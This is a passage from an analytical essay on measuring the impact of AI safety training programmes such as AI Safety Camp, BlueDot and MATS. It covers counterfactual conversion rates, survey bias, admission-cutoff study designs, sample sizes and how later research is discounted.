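With the small budget and a 10% rate, the camp produces ten researchers at $6,000 each. With the large budget and a 5% rate, it produces five at $60,000 each. The headline range of $12,000–$30,000 comes from pairing the small budget with the low rate ($60,000 ÷ 5) and the large budget with the high rate ($300,000 ÷ 10).

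Pairing the mixed cases would make sense if a larger budget made the camp better at converting people, but the data don't show whether it does. A funder also knows the camp's budget. The range is $6,000–$12,000 for a $60,000 camp and $30,000–$60,000 for a $300,000 camp. The headline range falls between these two and describes neither camp well.

The conversion rate matters more than the headline suggests. Here is the same division for all four rates, again with 100 participants:

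| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Within each column, the cost varies 13-fold, entirely because of different ways of estimating who would have entered the field anyway.

Holton and Yagudin compared their result with $53,000, the average annual size of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people learning to do AI safety work. They noted that the camp would cost a similar amount or less per additional researcher, even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. The comparison slightly favors the camp because its conversion rate comes from the years when it was smaller (the fourth camp had 32 participants besides project leads, and the ninth had 130), while the budget is for the later, larger version.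 The budget also leaves out participants' and project leads' time.

Converting new researchers into researcher-years requires knowing how long they stay in the field, and the assessment has no data on that. At $30,000 each, $1 million pays for about 33 people who have each published at least once. They would add about 160 discounted researcher-years if they stayed for eight years and the average discount were 0.6, as in the hypothetical fellowship earlier, but at most 33 if they published one paper and left after a year. Holton first converted the result to 333 QARYs per $1M, then cut that to about 75 after Joel Becker objected that it was too optimistic by the Center for AI Safety's rules. Holton added that a three-year delay before new researchers start work would halve the lower figure.

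### Three numerators for one BlueDot course

AI Safety Camp's career search inferred people's intentions from their publications, whereas BlueDot Impact had applications to its 2022 alignment course in which students described their career plans and their experience in AI safety. It received 450 applications and admitted 342 people, at a cost of roughly £440 each. Staff judged from the applications and CVs that 18 of those admitted were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for each student online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 now worked on it more or less full-time.

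The increase is therefore 105 people. Staff split them by what they had written on their application forms. Eighty-five had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had not planned that far. BlueDot claims to have sped up the 85's entry into the field and to have converted the 20, although it also writes, a little more cautiously, that "most of" the 20 would not be in the field without the course.

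Depending on which number goes on top, the course looks more than six times better or worse:

| People credited to the course | Who would have been in the field anyway | Implied *p*₀ | Added per 100 students | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | Nobody | 0% | 36 | £1,200 |
| 105 | The 18 who were there already | 5% | 31 | £1,400 |
| 20 | Those 18 and the 85 with plans | 30% | 6 | £7,500 |

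The 123 is only a placement count. The 105 is better, but a funder who accepts it credits the course with everything that happened to these people over two years in which the whole field was growing. The funder would have to believe that none of the 85 people who wanted to work in AI safety and had begun to plan for it would have entered the field without a reading course.

The figure of 20 is the only serious estimate of conversions among the three. Its main strength is that students described their plans before they took the course, so they didn't have to recall them later. But it assumes that students would have carried out those plans, and many people with tentative plans to change career never do. If a quarter of the 85 would have given up without the course, it converted 41 people instead of 20, and the cost per conversion falls to about £3,700. Applicants to a course on AI alignment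 also have a reason to sound keen on the subject, so some of the 85 may have been less committed than they claimed. On the other hand, a student with no plans in January 2022 might well have found the field by another route in the next two years, in which case the course deserves less credit.

Twenty people out of 123 is 16%, which lends some support to 80,000 Hours's working assumption that BlueDot's courses account for about a tenth of the careers its alumni now have in the field. However, the figure comes from one course four years ago and relies on the judgment of the people who ran it.

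The 20 also make up 5.8% of all students, which is close to AI Safety Camp's 7.9%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. BlueDot counted full-time work of any kind on AI safety, while Holton and Yagudin counted publications. A student who became an operations manager at a safety organisation would appear only in BlueDot's figure, and one who wrote a single paper and went back to software engineering could appear only in the camp's.

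### What MATS asked its alumni

In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure happens to be close to MATS's placement rate of about 80%, but it describes what alumni believe about one piece of research. A fellow who would certainly have joined the field and written a different paper could truthfully have given the same answer.

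The wording is also very permissive. "Possibly" covers everyone who can't rule it out, and MATS pooled those answers with the "probably" ones. AI Safety Camp's survey suggests how much the phrasing matters. Of the 20 people who answered a question about job and grant applications, 14 had mentioned the camp on one. Thirty per cent of respondents said the camp had greatly helped their careers, 17% called it pivotal, and only two people thought their camp work had been crucial to getting a grant or a safety job. These answers are compatible, but a programme that published only the most flattering one would report 70%, and one that published only the strictest would report about 10%.

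In its survey, MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had sped up their work, which Kidd considers its main purpose. Ten per cent said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Some of the strongest claims for MATS are about organisations. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, would not exist without it. If he is right, MATS's role in creating Apollo could outweigh many individual placements, but this is one founder's view of a complicated history. AI Safety Camp also counts two of Apollo's founders among its alumni.

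The hardest question about MATS is what its fellows would have done without it. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni say they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects fellows. Kidd partly answers this in his comments on the camp's assessment. He thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community, and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He says many of the people MATS turns away are already very capable and still can't find anything better to do. On this view, the fellows would have been just as motivated without MATS but much less well trained.

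Both arguments have some merit, but they bear on different parts of the estimate. Willingness to work unpaid is decent evidence that a fellow would have tried to enter the field, so it raises *p*₀. It is much weaker evidence that the attempt would have succeeded, or succeeded quickly. Kidd also says that many fellows gave up highly paid jobs in industry, or could have had them. This could mean that they had already decided on AI safety and would have left industry anyway, or that they would have stayed without a good place to go. The survey results don't show which.

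Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, accepted Kidd's account of the alternative for MATS but said it was wrong for the camp. People come to the camp at all stages, and because it is part-time and online, some keep their jobs and try research on the side. An estimate of *p*₀ for one programme doesn't automatically apply to another, even when some people attend both.

Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

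### Following fellows through public profiles

Survey results depend on who replies. Public profiles avoid that problem but depend on what people post about themselves. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight into a job. Of those profiles, 218 were from MATS and 118 were from GovAI, which works on AI governance.

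Clay also made a quick estimate of how many fellows were still in AI safety. He extracted the data with AI tools and classified each person by his own judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety, and he calls the results directional. When a reader was surprised by the high share, he pointed out that MATS had found a very similar one. The match is mildly reassuring about MATS's placement rate, because if satisfied alumni had been much more likely to answer its survey, Clay's search, which didn't depend on responses, should have found a noticeably lower share. But neither figure measures how many of these people MATS brought into the field.

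He estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, were working at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Whether a programme should count them is a matter of definition, but there are too few of them to change a placement rate much.

The dataset gives better evidence of how many routes into the field people had. Clay found that 139 of the 647 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship he was studying and 72 had done one after, including some who did both. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% went on to another. So roughly a fifth of fellows would still have had at least one other programme willing to take them if one had been removed. The true share with an alternative must be higher, since people who get a job after their first fellowship don't need to apply for a second.

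Clay took the low share with an earlier fellowship, about 12%, as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual routes into the field. But that share doesn't show how many people were new to AI safety, since someone can have spent a year reading about alignment and have several friends in the field without ever having been a fellow. According to Kidd, most applicants to MATS in early 2024 came through personal recommendations or had already taken BlueDot's introductory course.

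Clay's questions for future work include how many alumni are still in AI safety one, two and three years later. The answer would supply the missing *Y* in the camp's estimate. He thinks most of his questions have straightforward answers in the data, but he says he doesn't know how to work out what share of people would have entered the field without a given fellowship.

### Which way the errors run

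Most of the known problems with alumni reports push the estimates up, though by amounts that nobody has measured.

People who got a career out of a programme have more reason to answer its survey than people who left the field. MATS had a 46% response rate, so its 78% could correspond to anything from 36% of all alumni, if none of the non-respondents would have agreed, to 90%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely. For AI Safety Camp, the same calculation gives a range from 1.6% to above 90%, so we can learn almost nothing from its survey alone. Career searches reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone who still works in the field but has no website and an old LinkedIn page looks the same as someone who left.

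ML4Good, which runs in-person bootcamps on AI safety, has done more than most to address survey non-response. Applicants commit to filling in surveys after the bootcamp. Its 2026 impact assessment, published after Thomas-Walters's audit, gives a response rate, tries to extrapolate to non-respondents, and reports a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though only after the bootcamps had taken place. The assessment has no comparison group either, but ML4Good aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

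Gratitude is harder to correct for. Alumni often know the staff personally, and many still work in the same small field and may want a reference or a grant. This makes it awkward to tell the programme that it didn't change their lives. Hiring an outside firm helps a little, and Holton and Yagudin also promised respondents not to share anecdotes without permission.

Hindsight can distort the answers in both directions. People five years into a career in AI safety can easily credit one retreat or one mentor and forget two other programmes that would have taken them. They can just as easily feel that they were always going to end up in the field, and forget how unsure they were at the time. BlueDot's use of application forms is the best safeguard against this in any of these studies, and it takes little extra work because programmes ask applicants about their plans anyway. It would help more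 to ask applicants for the probability that they will be working in AI safety two years later, since a programme could then at least compare those forecasts with what happened.

Even a perfect survey would struggle to show who would have entered the field anyway, because programmes recruit people who are already interested. Jamie Bernardi, who ran AI Safety Fundamentals at BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that for this reason a course's organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps were due to it. Holton and Yagudin list the same problem first among the weaknesses of their own estimate. Of the 105 people who entered the field after BlueDot's course, 85 had told BlueDot beforehand that they wanted to.

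## Comparing accepted with rejected applicants

Applicants who narrowly miss a place on a fellowship are usually about as keen on AI safety as those who narrowly get one, so if the two groups' careers later diverge, prior interest is unlikely to be the reason. Rejected applicants are therefore an obvious source of evidence about *p*₀, and programmes already have their names and contact details. But Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes in 2026 and found that none had published a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants.

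### The audit

Her list included BlueDot Impact's courses, AI Safety Camp, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme. She used AI to search for each programme's claims about its impact, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
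| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The audit covers only public material, so some programmes may have made comparisons they did not publish. ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, had already written an impact assessment for a funding application and published it only after the audit appeared.

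Thomas-Walters also noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to disclose the least. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd replied that the camp probably did so because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programmes had little incentive to do the same. His explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that large funders haven't made publishing evidence a condition of their grants.

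### Using the admission cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which estimates a programme's effect from the jump in outcomes at its admission cutoff. Selectors can't reliably tell the last person they admit from the first person they reject, so the two should have had similar prospects before one of them was admitted.

An analyst takes each applicant's score and that round's cutoff from old application records, and chooses an outcome to measure before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, and publication as a secondary one. Someone then looks up the accepted and rejected applicants on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the results don't depend on who answers a survey.

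The discussion under her post added two safeguards. The first was to publish a timestamped analysis plan before anyone sees the data, because, as a commenter pointed out, a programme could otherwise run the study privately and release it only if the result was flattering. The second was that whoever classifies people's careers shouldn't know which applicants were accepted. Alumni list their fellowships on their profiles, so someone would have to remove those lines first.

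In a hypothetical programme that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more, the results might look like this:

| Score | Decision | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | Rejected | 44% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 48% |
| 70–74 | Admitted | 60% |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 64% |

With equal numbers in each band, 62% of the admitted applicants work in the field and 46% of the rejected ones do, a gap of 16 points. Comparing only the two bands next to the cutoff reduces the gap to 12 points. Part of that gap still reflects differences between the applicants, because the share rises by four points from one band to the next on both sides of the cutoff. Without the programme, the 70–74 band, just above the cutoff, would probably have reached 52%, so the estimated effect is eight points. This effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀ in the general formula, for people near the cutoff.

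The 8-point estimate is also the effect of being offered a place, rather than of attending. If only 80% of those admitted attend, and an offer does nothing for the rest, the effect on those who attend is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points.

The design works only if the score decided who got in. One commenter, who hires technical staff in industry, warned that panellists often use the same score to mean different things. Noisy scoring doesn't bias the comparison at the cutoff, and it makes applicants on either side more alike. Discretion is a bigger problem, because if staff can raise a favourite from 69 to a passing 70, applicants just above the cutoff are no longer comparable with those just below it. Kidd says that mentors at MATS make the final choice of fellows and staff only help. MATS may therefore have a separate cutoff for each mentor, or none that an analyst could recover from the records.

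Using old scores also raises a privacy problem, because applicants supplied their information for an admission decision, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters says programmes would need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification, and should analyse the records without names. She recommends adding a consent box to the application form for future rounds.

### Near misses on research grants

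Thomas-Walters's closest academic precedent is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), which followed recent PhDs who had applied for a Dutch early-career research grant worth €250,000. The funder used a strict score cutoff, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. The researchers compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers.

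| Outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also collected about €180,000 more in later grants. Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ significantly in later funding, which is good evidence that the grant itself caused the difference.

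However, Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the threshold. The grant advanced people's careers without measurably increasing their research output. A safety fellowship could do the same, and it would look like a success in a study that measured only employment after 18 months. Publication therefore matters more than its secondary place in Thomas-Walters's proposal suggests, although publication counts miss a lot of useful work.

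The application figures also show that part of the winners' advantage came from losers who stopped applying for grants. If rejection from a fellowship similarly puts people off AI safety, near misses will do worse than if the programme had never existed, and the comparison will overstate the programme's benefit.

The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint, repeats the analysis across 14 programmes from six funders. Of the people who had won early-career funding, 26% later won a larger grant, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants. A placement rate can mislead a funder in the same way, because it includes grantees who would have found positions without the grant.

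An effect can also fade. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang et al., 2019) found that scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health received $0.29M less from that agency over the next five years, but that the difference disappeared in the five years after that. A fellowship study that stopped at 18 months couldn't distinguish people who entered the field late from those who never did. Checking the same public profiles again at three and five years would cost little.

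### How many applicants a study needs

Fellowship cohorts are small. Thomas-Walters puts them at 60 fellows for MATS, 30 for the technical bootcamp ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, though Kidd says a typical MATS cohort has over 100.

A simple comparison between two equal groups shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the near misses end up in AI safety anyway, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The smallest difference that the study can reliably detect is roughly

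difference = 2.8 × √(2 × *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀) ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of people on each side. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With 60 people a side, the square root is about 0.091 and the detectable difference is about 26 points. The programme would have to raise the share in AI safety from 50% to 76% before the study could be relied on to notice.

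| True effect, in percentage points | People needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 26 | 60 |
| 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 390 |
| 5 | 1,600 |

A fellowship that moved one fellow in ten into the field could be well worth its cost, but a study of a single cohort would usually fail to detect the effect. If a study with 60 people in each group found a difference of ten percentage points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to +28. A funder would be wrong to read that as "no effect". One commenter on the audit noted that showing a programme does nothing requires a different test, and that a funder can still update on weak evidence.

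These figures also overstate the proposed design's statistical power, because they assume that the two groups are alike, as they would be after a lottery. A regression discontinuity study has to estimate how outcomes rise with the score as well as how far they jump at the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly around the cutoff and the analyst fits a straight line on each side, that takes four times as many people as a lottery. Detecting a ten-point effect would then need nearly 1,600 people a side. With 60 a side, the smallest detectable effect would be about 51 points, but the largest possible increase is 50 points if half the group would have entered the field anyway.

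Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data, measuring each applicant's distance from the relevant cutoff. If there are still too few people, she would compare admitted applicants with near misses. That comparison could detect a ten-point effect if 20 cohorts each supplied 20 people from above the cutoff and 20 from below. Weronika Żurek, whose review of talent constraints Thomas-Walters cites, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research programmes in 2026, so the field as a whole is large enough to supply them.

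ML4Good might have enough applicants for a rough comparison on its own. It has run around 12 bootcamps a year, each accepting about 20 of the roughly 40 people it interviewed. That gives roughly 240 accepted and 240 rejected applicants a year, enough to detect a 13-point difference, although some of those rejected would not have been near misses.

Thomas-Walters acknowledges that pooling gives an average over several programmes, which can't show which of them work. The average could be good even if one fellowship does nothing. Many people also apply to several programmes, so the same person can be accepted by one and narrowly rejected by another, and the analyst can't treat those two records as independent.

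### What the comparison would measure

Several readers objected that the applicants near the cutoff aren't the ones who matter. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good said it runs a bootcamp of 15 mostly for the best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The commenter added that staff can usually tell in advance who won't be among those three. Comparing the 15th- and 16th-ranked applicants would not measure the bootcamp's effect on the top three.

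Thomas-Walters accepted that her design gives only a local estimate. She thinks it is probably the most useful number for a funder deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but not for one deciding whether the programme should exist. She also argued that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find a safety job without the programme, so it may have its largest effect near the cutoff.

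She may be right about the probabilities, but even a small change in them can matter for an exceptional researcher. If a top fellow's work is worth ten times a marginal fellow's, raising the top fellow's chance of entering the field by two points is worth as much as raising the marginal fellow's by 20. A near-miss study can't measure that two-point change, and neither can any other study of a realistic size, so funders will have to judge the best fellows case by case.

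Near misses also go on to other programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges organisations to redirect the people they turn down and help them improve. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* reproduces a letter in which the Lisbon AI Safety Hub invites a rejected applicant to its meetups, lectures and hackathon, and asks them to reapply for the next cohort. The comparison group has therefore received some of the treatment.

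Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of entering the field by ten points compared with no programme, and 30% of narrowly rejected applicants join an equally good programme elsewhere. Comparing accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected will then show a gain of seven points. Even a simple two-group study would need about 800 people per group to detect that, twice as many as for a ten-point gain. Seven points is the right estimate for a funder deciding whether to expand this fellowship while the others continue, but it is too low for a funder asking what would happen if they all closed. Coefficient Giving funds enough of the field that it may need to ask both questions.

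The commenter from ML4Good also disputed that cutoffs are arbitrary, saying that some programmes set an absolute standard and would have run a cohort of 25 if 25 people had met it. This matters less than it seems, because the design needs a cutoff that staff apply consistently and doesn't require a shortage of places. The commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th applicants anyway.

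In the discussion of *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, one participant guessed that the bar for the marginal fellow had stayed roughly the same while programmes grew. Pivotal, for instance, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If that guess is right, analysts could pool narrowly rejected applicants from different years without mixing very different kinds of people.

### Whether to randomise admissions

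A lottery would give cleaner evidence than a cutoff. A commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS try one for a single round, drawing fellows at random from its best applicants. Kidd objected. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters, and even slightly worse fellows could waste the time of the most valuable mentors. The mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and MATS can't make them accept someone they don't want. "Mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client", he wrote. He also objected to the long wait for evidence, since the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

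The delay is a weak reason not to start a lottery. MATS has run for several years, so a lottery in an early cohort would have produced results by now. Kidd's point about mentors is stronger. If mentors can tell good fellows from mediocre ones, then under a lottery over the whole applicant pool they would spend months working with people they would never have picked, and some mentors might stop volunteering.

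Mentored programmes elsewhere have randomised their admissions. *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) reports on two programmes in Poland that help women move into technology jobs. One offered four months of one-to-one mentoring by an experienced professional, and the other was an online course, costing about $15 a person, in building a portfolio. Both had more applicants than places, so the researchers allocated places at random. Each programme raised the chance of finding a technology job by over 40%. However, a MATS mentor has more at stake in the choice of fellow, because the fellow works on the mentor's own research.

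A partial lottery would answer much of Kidd's objection. A programme could admit its clear favourites as usual, then fill the last 20 places by lottery from 40 applicants whom mentors would be equally happy to take, so no mentor would have to accept an unwanted fellow. Another commenter thought that the ranking among good applicants is mostly noise, and that a lottery would be fair if the programme announced it beforehand. The study would also avoid the fourfold sample-size penalty of a regression discontinuity design, so 20 rounds across the field would be enough to detect a ten-point effect. Like that design, it would leave out the best applicants.

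Thomas-Walters's retrospective study avoids the dispute because it needs no change to admissions. When Kidd said that MATS feels constantly in a "wartime mentality", Thomas-Walters replied that this was a reason to prefer her design. Kidd suggested a database of everyone working in AI safety that records how each person entered the field. This would show common routes in, but without data on rejected applicants who left the field, it would not show who would have entered anyway.

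### Evaluations that funders keep private

Better evidence may already exist. Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving has made several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them publicly. He runs MATS, so his claim that they took place is credible. He also expects that Coefficient Giving has done the same for its other large grantees, but that is less certain. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these investigations included rejected applicants or whether they mainly collected alumni's opinions in more depth.

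Kidd suspected that these evaluations might be better than an independent one, because judging AI safety work takes technical knowledge that few impact analysts have. Other commenters replied that grantmakers are not trained evaluators and that a funder checking its own grants has an obvious bias. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best, and said he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest. The two sides are partly talking about different skills, since judging a fellow's research takes expertise in AI safety, while anyone careful can check whether a rejected applicant now works at a safety organisation.

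Coefficient Giving's publications on careers grants do little to settle the matter. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes $13.1M in awards by the effective giving and careers team to 28 organisations, chosen from 474 applications. The awards went mostly to work outside AI safety, and global health was the largest single focus. The team estimates that each dollar will create about $5,500 of social benefit, and calls its estimates early and uncertain. It judged career-advice and fellowship programmes in six countries by how many career changes they could bring about for their budget, but doesn't give those numbers or explain how it estimated what people would have done otherwise.

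The same funder has been more open where the outcome is money. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* reports that ten fundraising organisations it supports moved about $14M in 2025, then adjusts that total for quality and for what donors would have given anyway. Career outcomes need the same adjustment, although they are harder to count than donations. The careers team has noticed how differently its applicants track their results and is considering a project to set clearer standards. If those standards included a single definition of working in AI safety, a common follow-up date and a consent box for rejected applicants, programmes could pool their data without reconciling their records afterwards.

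## New entrants, earlier entrants and the discounting of later work

The 85 students who told BlueDot in advance that they wanted to work in AI safety should still count for something, because the course may have led them to enter the field sooner. Their value depends on how much sooner they entered because of the course, and on how much a year of research now is worth compared with a year later.

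### How much sooner

In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Kidd argued that many MATS fellows might still have entered the field without the programme, but would have taken much longer to become competent. Training a researcher is slow, and many people drop out. Mentors are scarce, and trainees often need an apprenticeship because much of what mentors know isn't written down. Kidd wants funders to judge MATS by how well it turns people who understand the problem into people who can work on solutions and get hired, taking speed and mentors' time into account.

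In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS says it has "accelerated 446 fellows", which seems to be the number who have taken part. In the survey that Kidd quotes under *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, only 10% of alumni reported a publication more than six months sooner, and 14% one to six months sooner. If the first group gained an average of nine months and the second three and a half, 100 alumni would have gained just under 12 years in total, or about six weeks each.

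This could easily understate the effect on careers. The question was about a publication, and someone can publish a paper no sooner than they otherwise would have and still become a capable researcher a year earlier. Alumni who thought their paper would never have existed otherwise also had no delay to report. Individual accounts suggest some larger gains. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, thinks something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner.

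Thomas-Walters replied to Kidd that acceleration might be easier to study than conversion, because researchers can observe how long people take to get their first role. They could compare the share of fellows who had found a role with the share of near-miss applicants who had, month by month, and add up the gaps. If fellows were ten percentage points ahead for a year and the near-miss applicants then caught up, the programme would have added a tenth of a year per fellow and converted nobody. If the near-miss applicants never caught up, the gap would reflect conversions.

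### Conversion and acceleration on one scale

Suppose useful research ends *T* years from now, either because AI systems take it over or because the danger has passed. Count the first year of research in full and each later year at 0.8 of the one before. Then *n* years of research starting now are worth

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Ten years are worth about 4.5, and an endless career is worth 5. (The Center for AI Safety's models also discount within the first year, so a full career comes to about 4.5 there.)

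Now suppose that, with the programme, someone starts research *t* years from now. If they would never have entered otherwise, the programme gains everything they do until *T*. If they would have entered *a* years later, it gains only the years in between:

conversion = 5 × (0.8ᵗ − 0.8ᵀ)

acceleration = 5 × (0.8ᵗ − 0.8ᵗ⁺ᵃ)

The second formula doesn't include the end date *T*, because the person does the same research after *t* + *a* in both cases. It holds only if they would have arrived before *T*. Someone who would have arrived later counts as a conversion, even if they were certain to enter the field eventually.

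Converting a person who can start today and has ten years of useful research left is worth 4.5 discounted years. Bringing such a person's start forward by half a year, to today, is worth 0.53 discounted years, slightly more than half because the first half of a year counts for a little more than the second. One conversion is therefore worth about 8.5 of these accelerations, compared with 20 without discounting.

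By this measure, the time gained by 100 MATS alumni in the survey is worth a little under three conversions. If MATS converts even five of every 100 fellows, it may do more good through conversions than through the acceleration it reports, although Kidd considers acceleration the program's main purpose.

Conversions lose value quickly as training time grows. Converting an undergraduate who will start research in three years adds 2.0 discounted years instead of 4.5. Those 2.0 years equal about four half-year accelerations today. Converting that student adds nothing if useful research ends in three years.

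### Why discount later research

The 20% rate comes from the Center's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which argues that subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. Good work makes more difference in a field of three researchers than in a field of 300, and early researchers influence what everyone else works on. For example, the paper suggests that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. The paper also considers a rate of 30% plausible, and says that shorter timelines (an earlier arrival of very capable AI) would raise the rate.

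The growth of AI safety as a whole gives a similar figure. If the field had 50 people in 2017 and 1,000 in 2025, which roughly matches 80,000 Hours' estimate, it grew by 45% a year. If a year of research matters in proportion to its share of all the work done at the time, each year was worth 31% less than the one before. But growth should slow as the field matures, and at 10% a year the same reasoning gives a discount of only 9%.

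A funder who sets an end date for useful research should be careful about also raising the discount rate to account for short timelines, because that would count the same risk twice.

The modellers acknowledge an opposing view that the most valuable safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which will only exist later. They reply that language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that work on honesty, transparency and dangerous capabilities should carry over to later systems. They concede that research on deception and power-seeking would become more relevant once people built agents out of language models. Such agents have since become common, so on this point their own reasoning favours later work.

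In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general case for waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Researchers who start early may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or work hard at something that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. By contrast, he thought movement building could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early, because early recruits can recruit others.

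If Ord was right, a funder in 2014 should have paid for recruitment first and for most of the research later. But he expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years after he wrote, and 12 of those years have passed. He also made an exception for early research that attracts academics and donors or shows which problems matter, which is close to the Center's reason for valuing early research. Both arguments are reasons to favour people who open up a new topic, but much weaker reasons to pay a 20% premium for a junior researcher's extra paper on an established one.

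The choice of discount rate matters a lot for students, who may not finish a PhD for eight years. In the last column below, both people start now and ten years of useful research remain.

| Value of a year of research | Years of research in eight years' time that equal one year now | Half-year accelerations that equal one conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 30% a year | 17 | 5.9 |
| Falls by 20% a year | 6.0 | 8.5 |
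| Stays the same | 1 | 20 |
| Rises by 20% a year | 0.23 | 54 |

A funder who thinks later research is better should put much more weight on bringing in new people, including students, and much less on helping existing recruits start a few months sooner.

### From 333 to 75

Sam Holton's estimate for AI Safety Camp fell from 333 to about 75 QARYs per $1M, and discounting accounts for over half of the drop. He had originally credited each new researcher with ten discounted years.

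Joel Becker pointed out that at a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years. He also said that Holton had left out the Center's role weights. Holton then discounted ten calendar years of work to about 4.5. After looking at the jobs participants took afterward, he assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the engineers' work.

| Step | Calculation | QARYs per $1M |
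|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10 ÷ $30,000 | 333 |
| Discount ten years of work at 20% | 333 × 0.45 | 150 |
| Count only the half who become scientists | 150 ÷ 2 | 75 |
| Delay the start by three years | 75 × 0.8³ | 38 |

Ignoring the engineers makes little difference. If the other half were all engineers, counting each as a tenth of a scientist would raise the 75 to about 82. The last row assumes people still do ten years of research after the delay. If useful research ends ten years from now, they also lose three years of work, and the figure drops to 34.

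These figures aren't on the same scale as the Center's 170 QARYs per $1M for funding a scientist directly. Holton's revised figure is for new researchers of average ability working on a topic of standard relevance, while the Center's scientist scores ten on both ability and relevance. If the scientist scored one on both, direct funding would produce only about 1.7 QARYs per $1M. The camp would then look far better than direct funding, even after the three-year delay, provided that it converts people at $30,000 each and they stay for ten years.

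Holton's calculation also leaves out acceleration. At $30,000 per conversion, a $300,000 camp with 100 participants converts ten of them, adding about 45 discounted years before any adjustment for role. If the camp also led 20 others to enter the field six months earlier, that would add about 11 years, or nearly a quarter more. Holton has no estimate of how many people entered earlier because of the camp, though a third of the survey respondents said it gave them a nudge.

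### Whether newcomers arrive in time

In 2026, commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued about whether people entering the field now would have time to contribute. One expected AI systems to outperform top human experts by 2028. They guessed that about half of those who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year would never reach "intelligence escape velocity", meaning they would always lag behind the best AI systems at research. The commenter would already have started giving lower priority to programmes for beginners.

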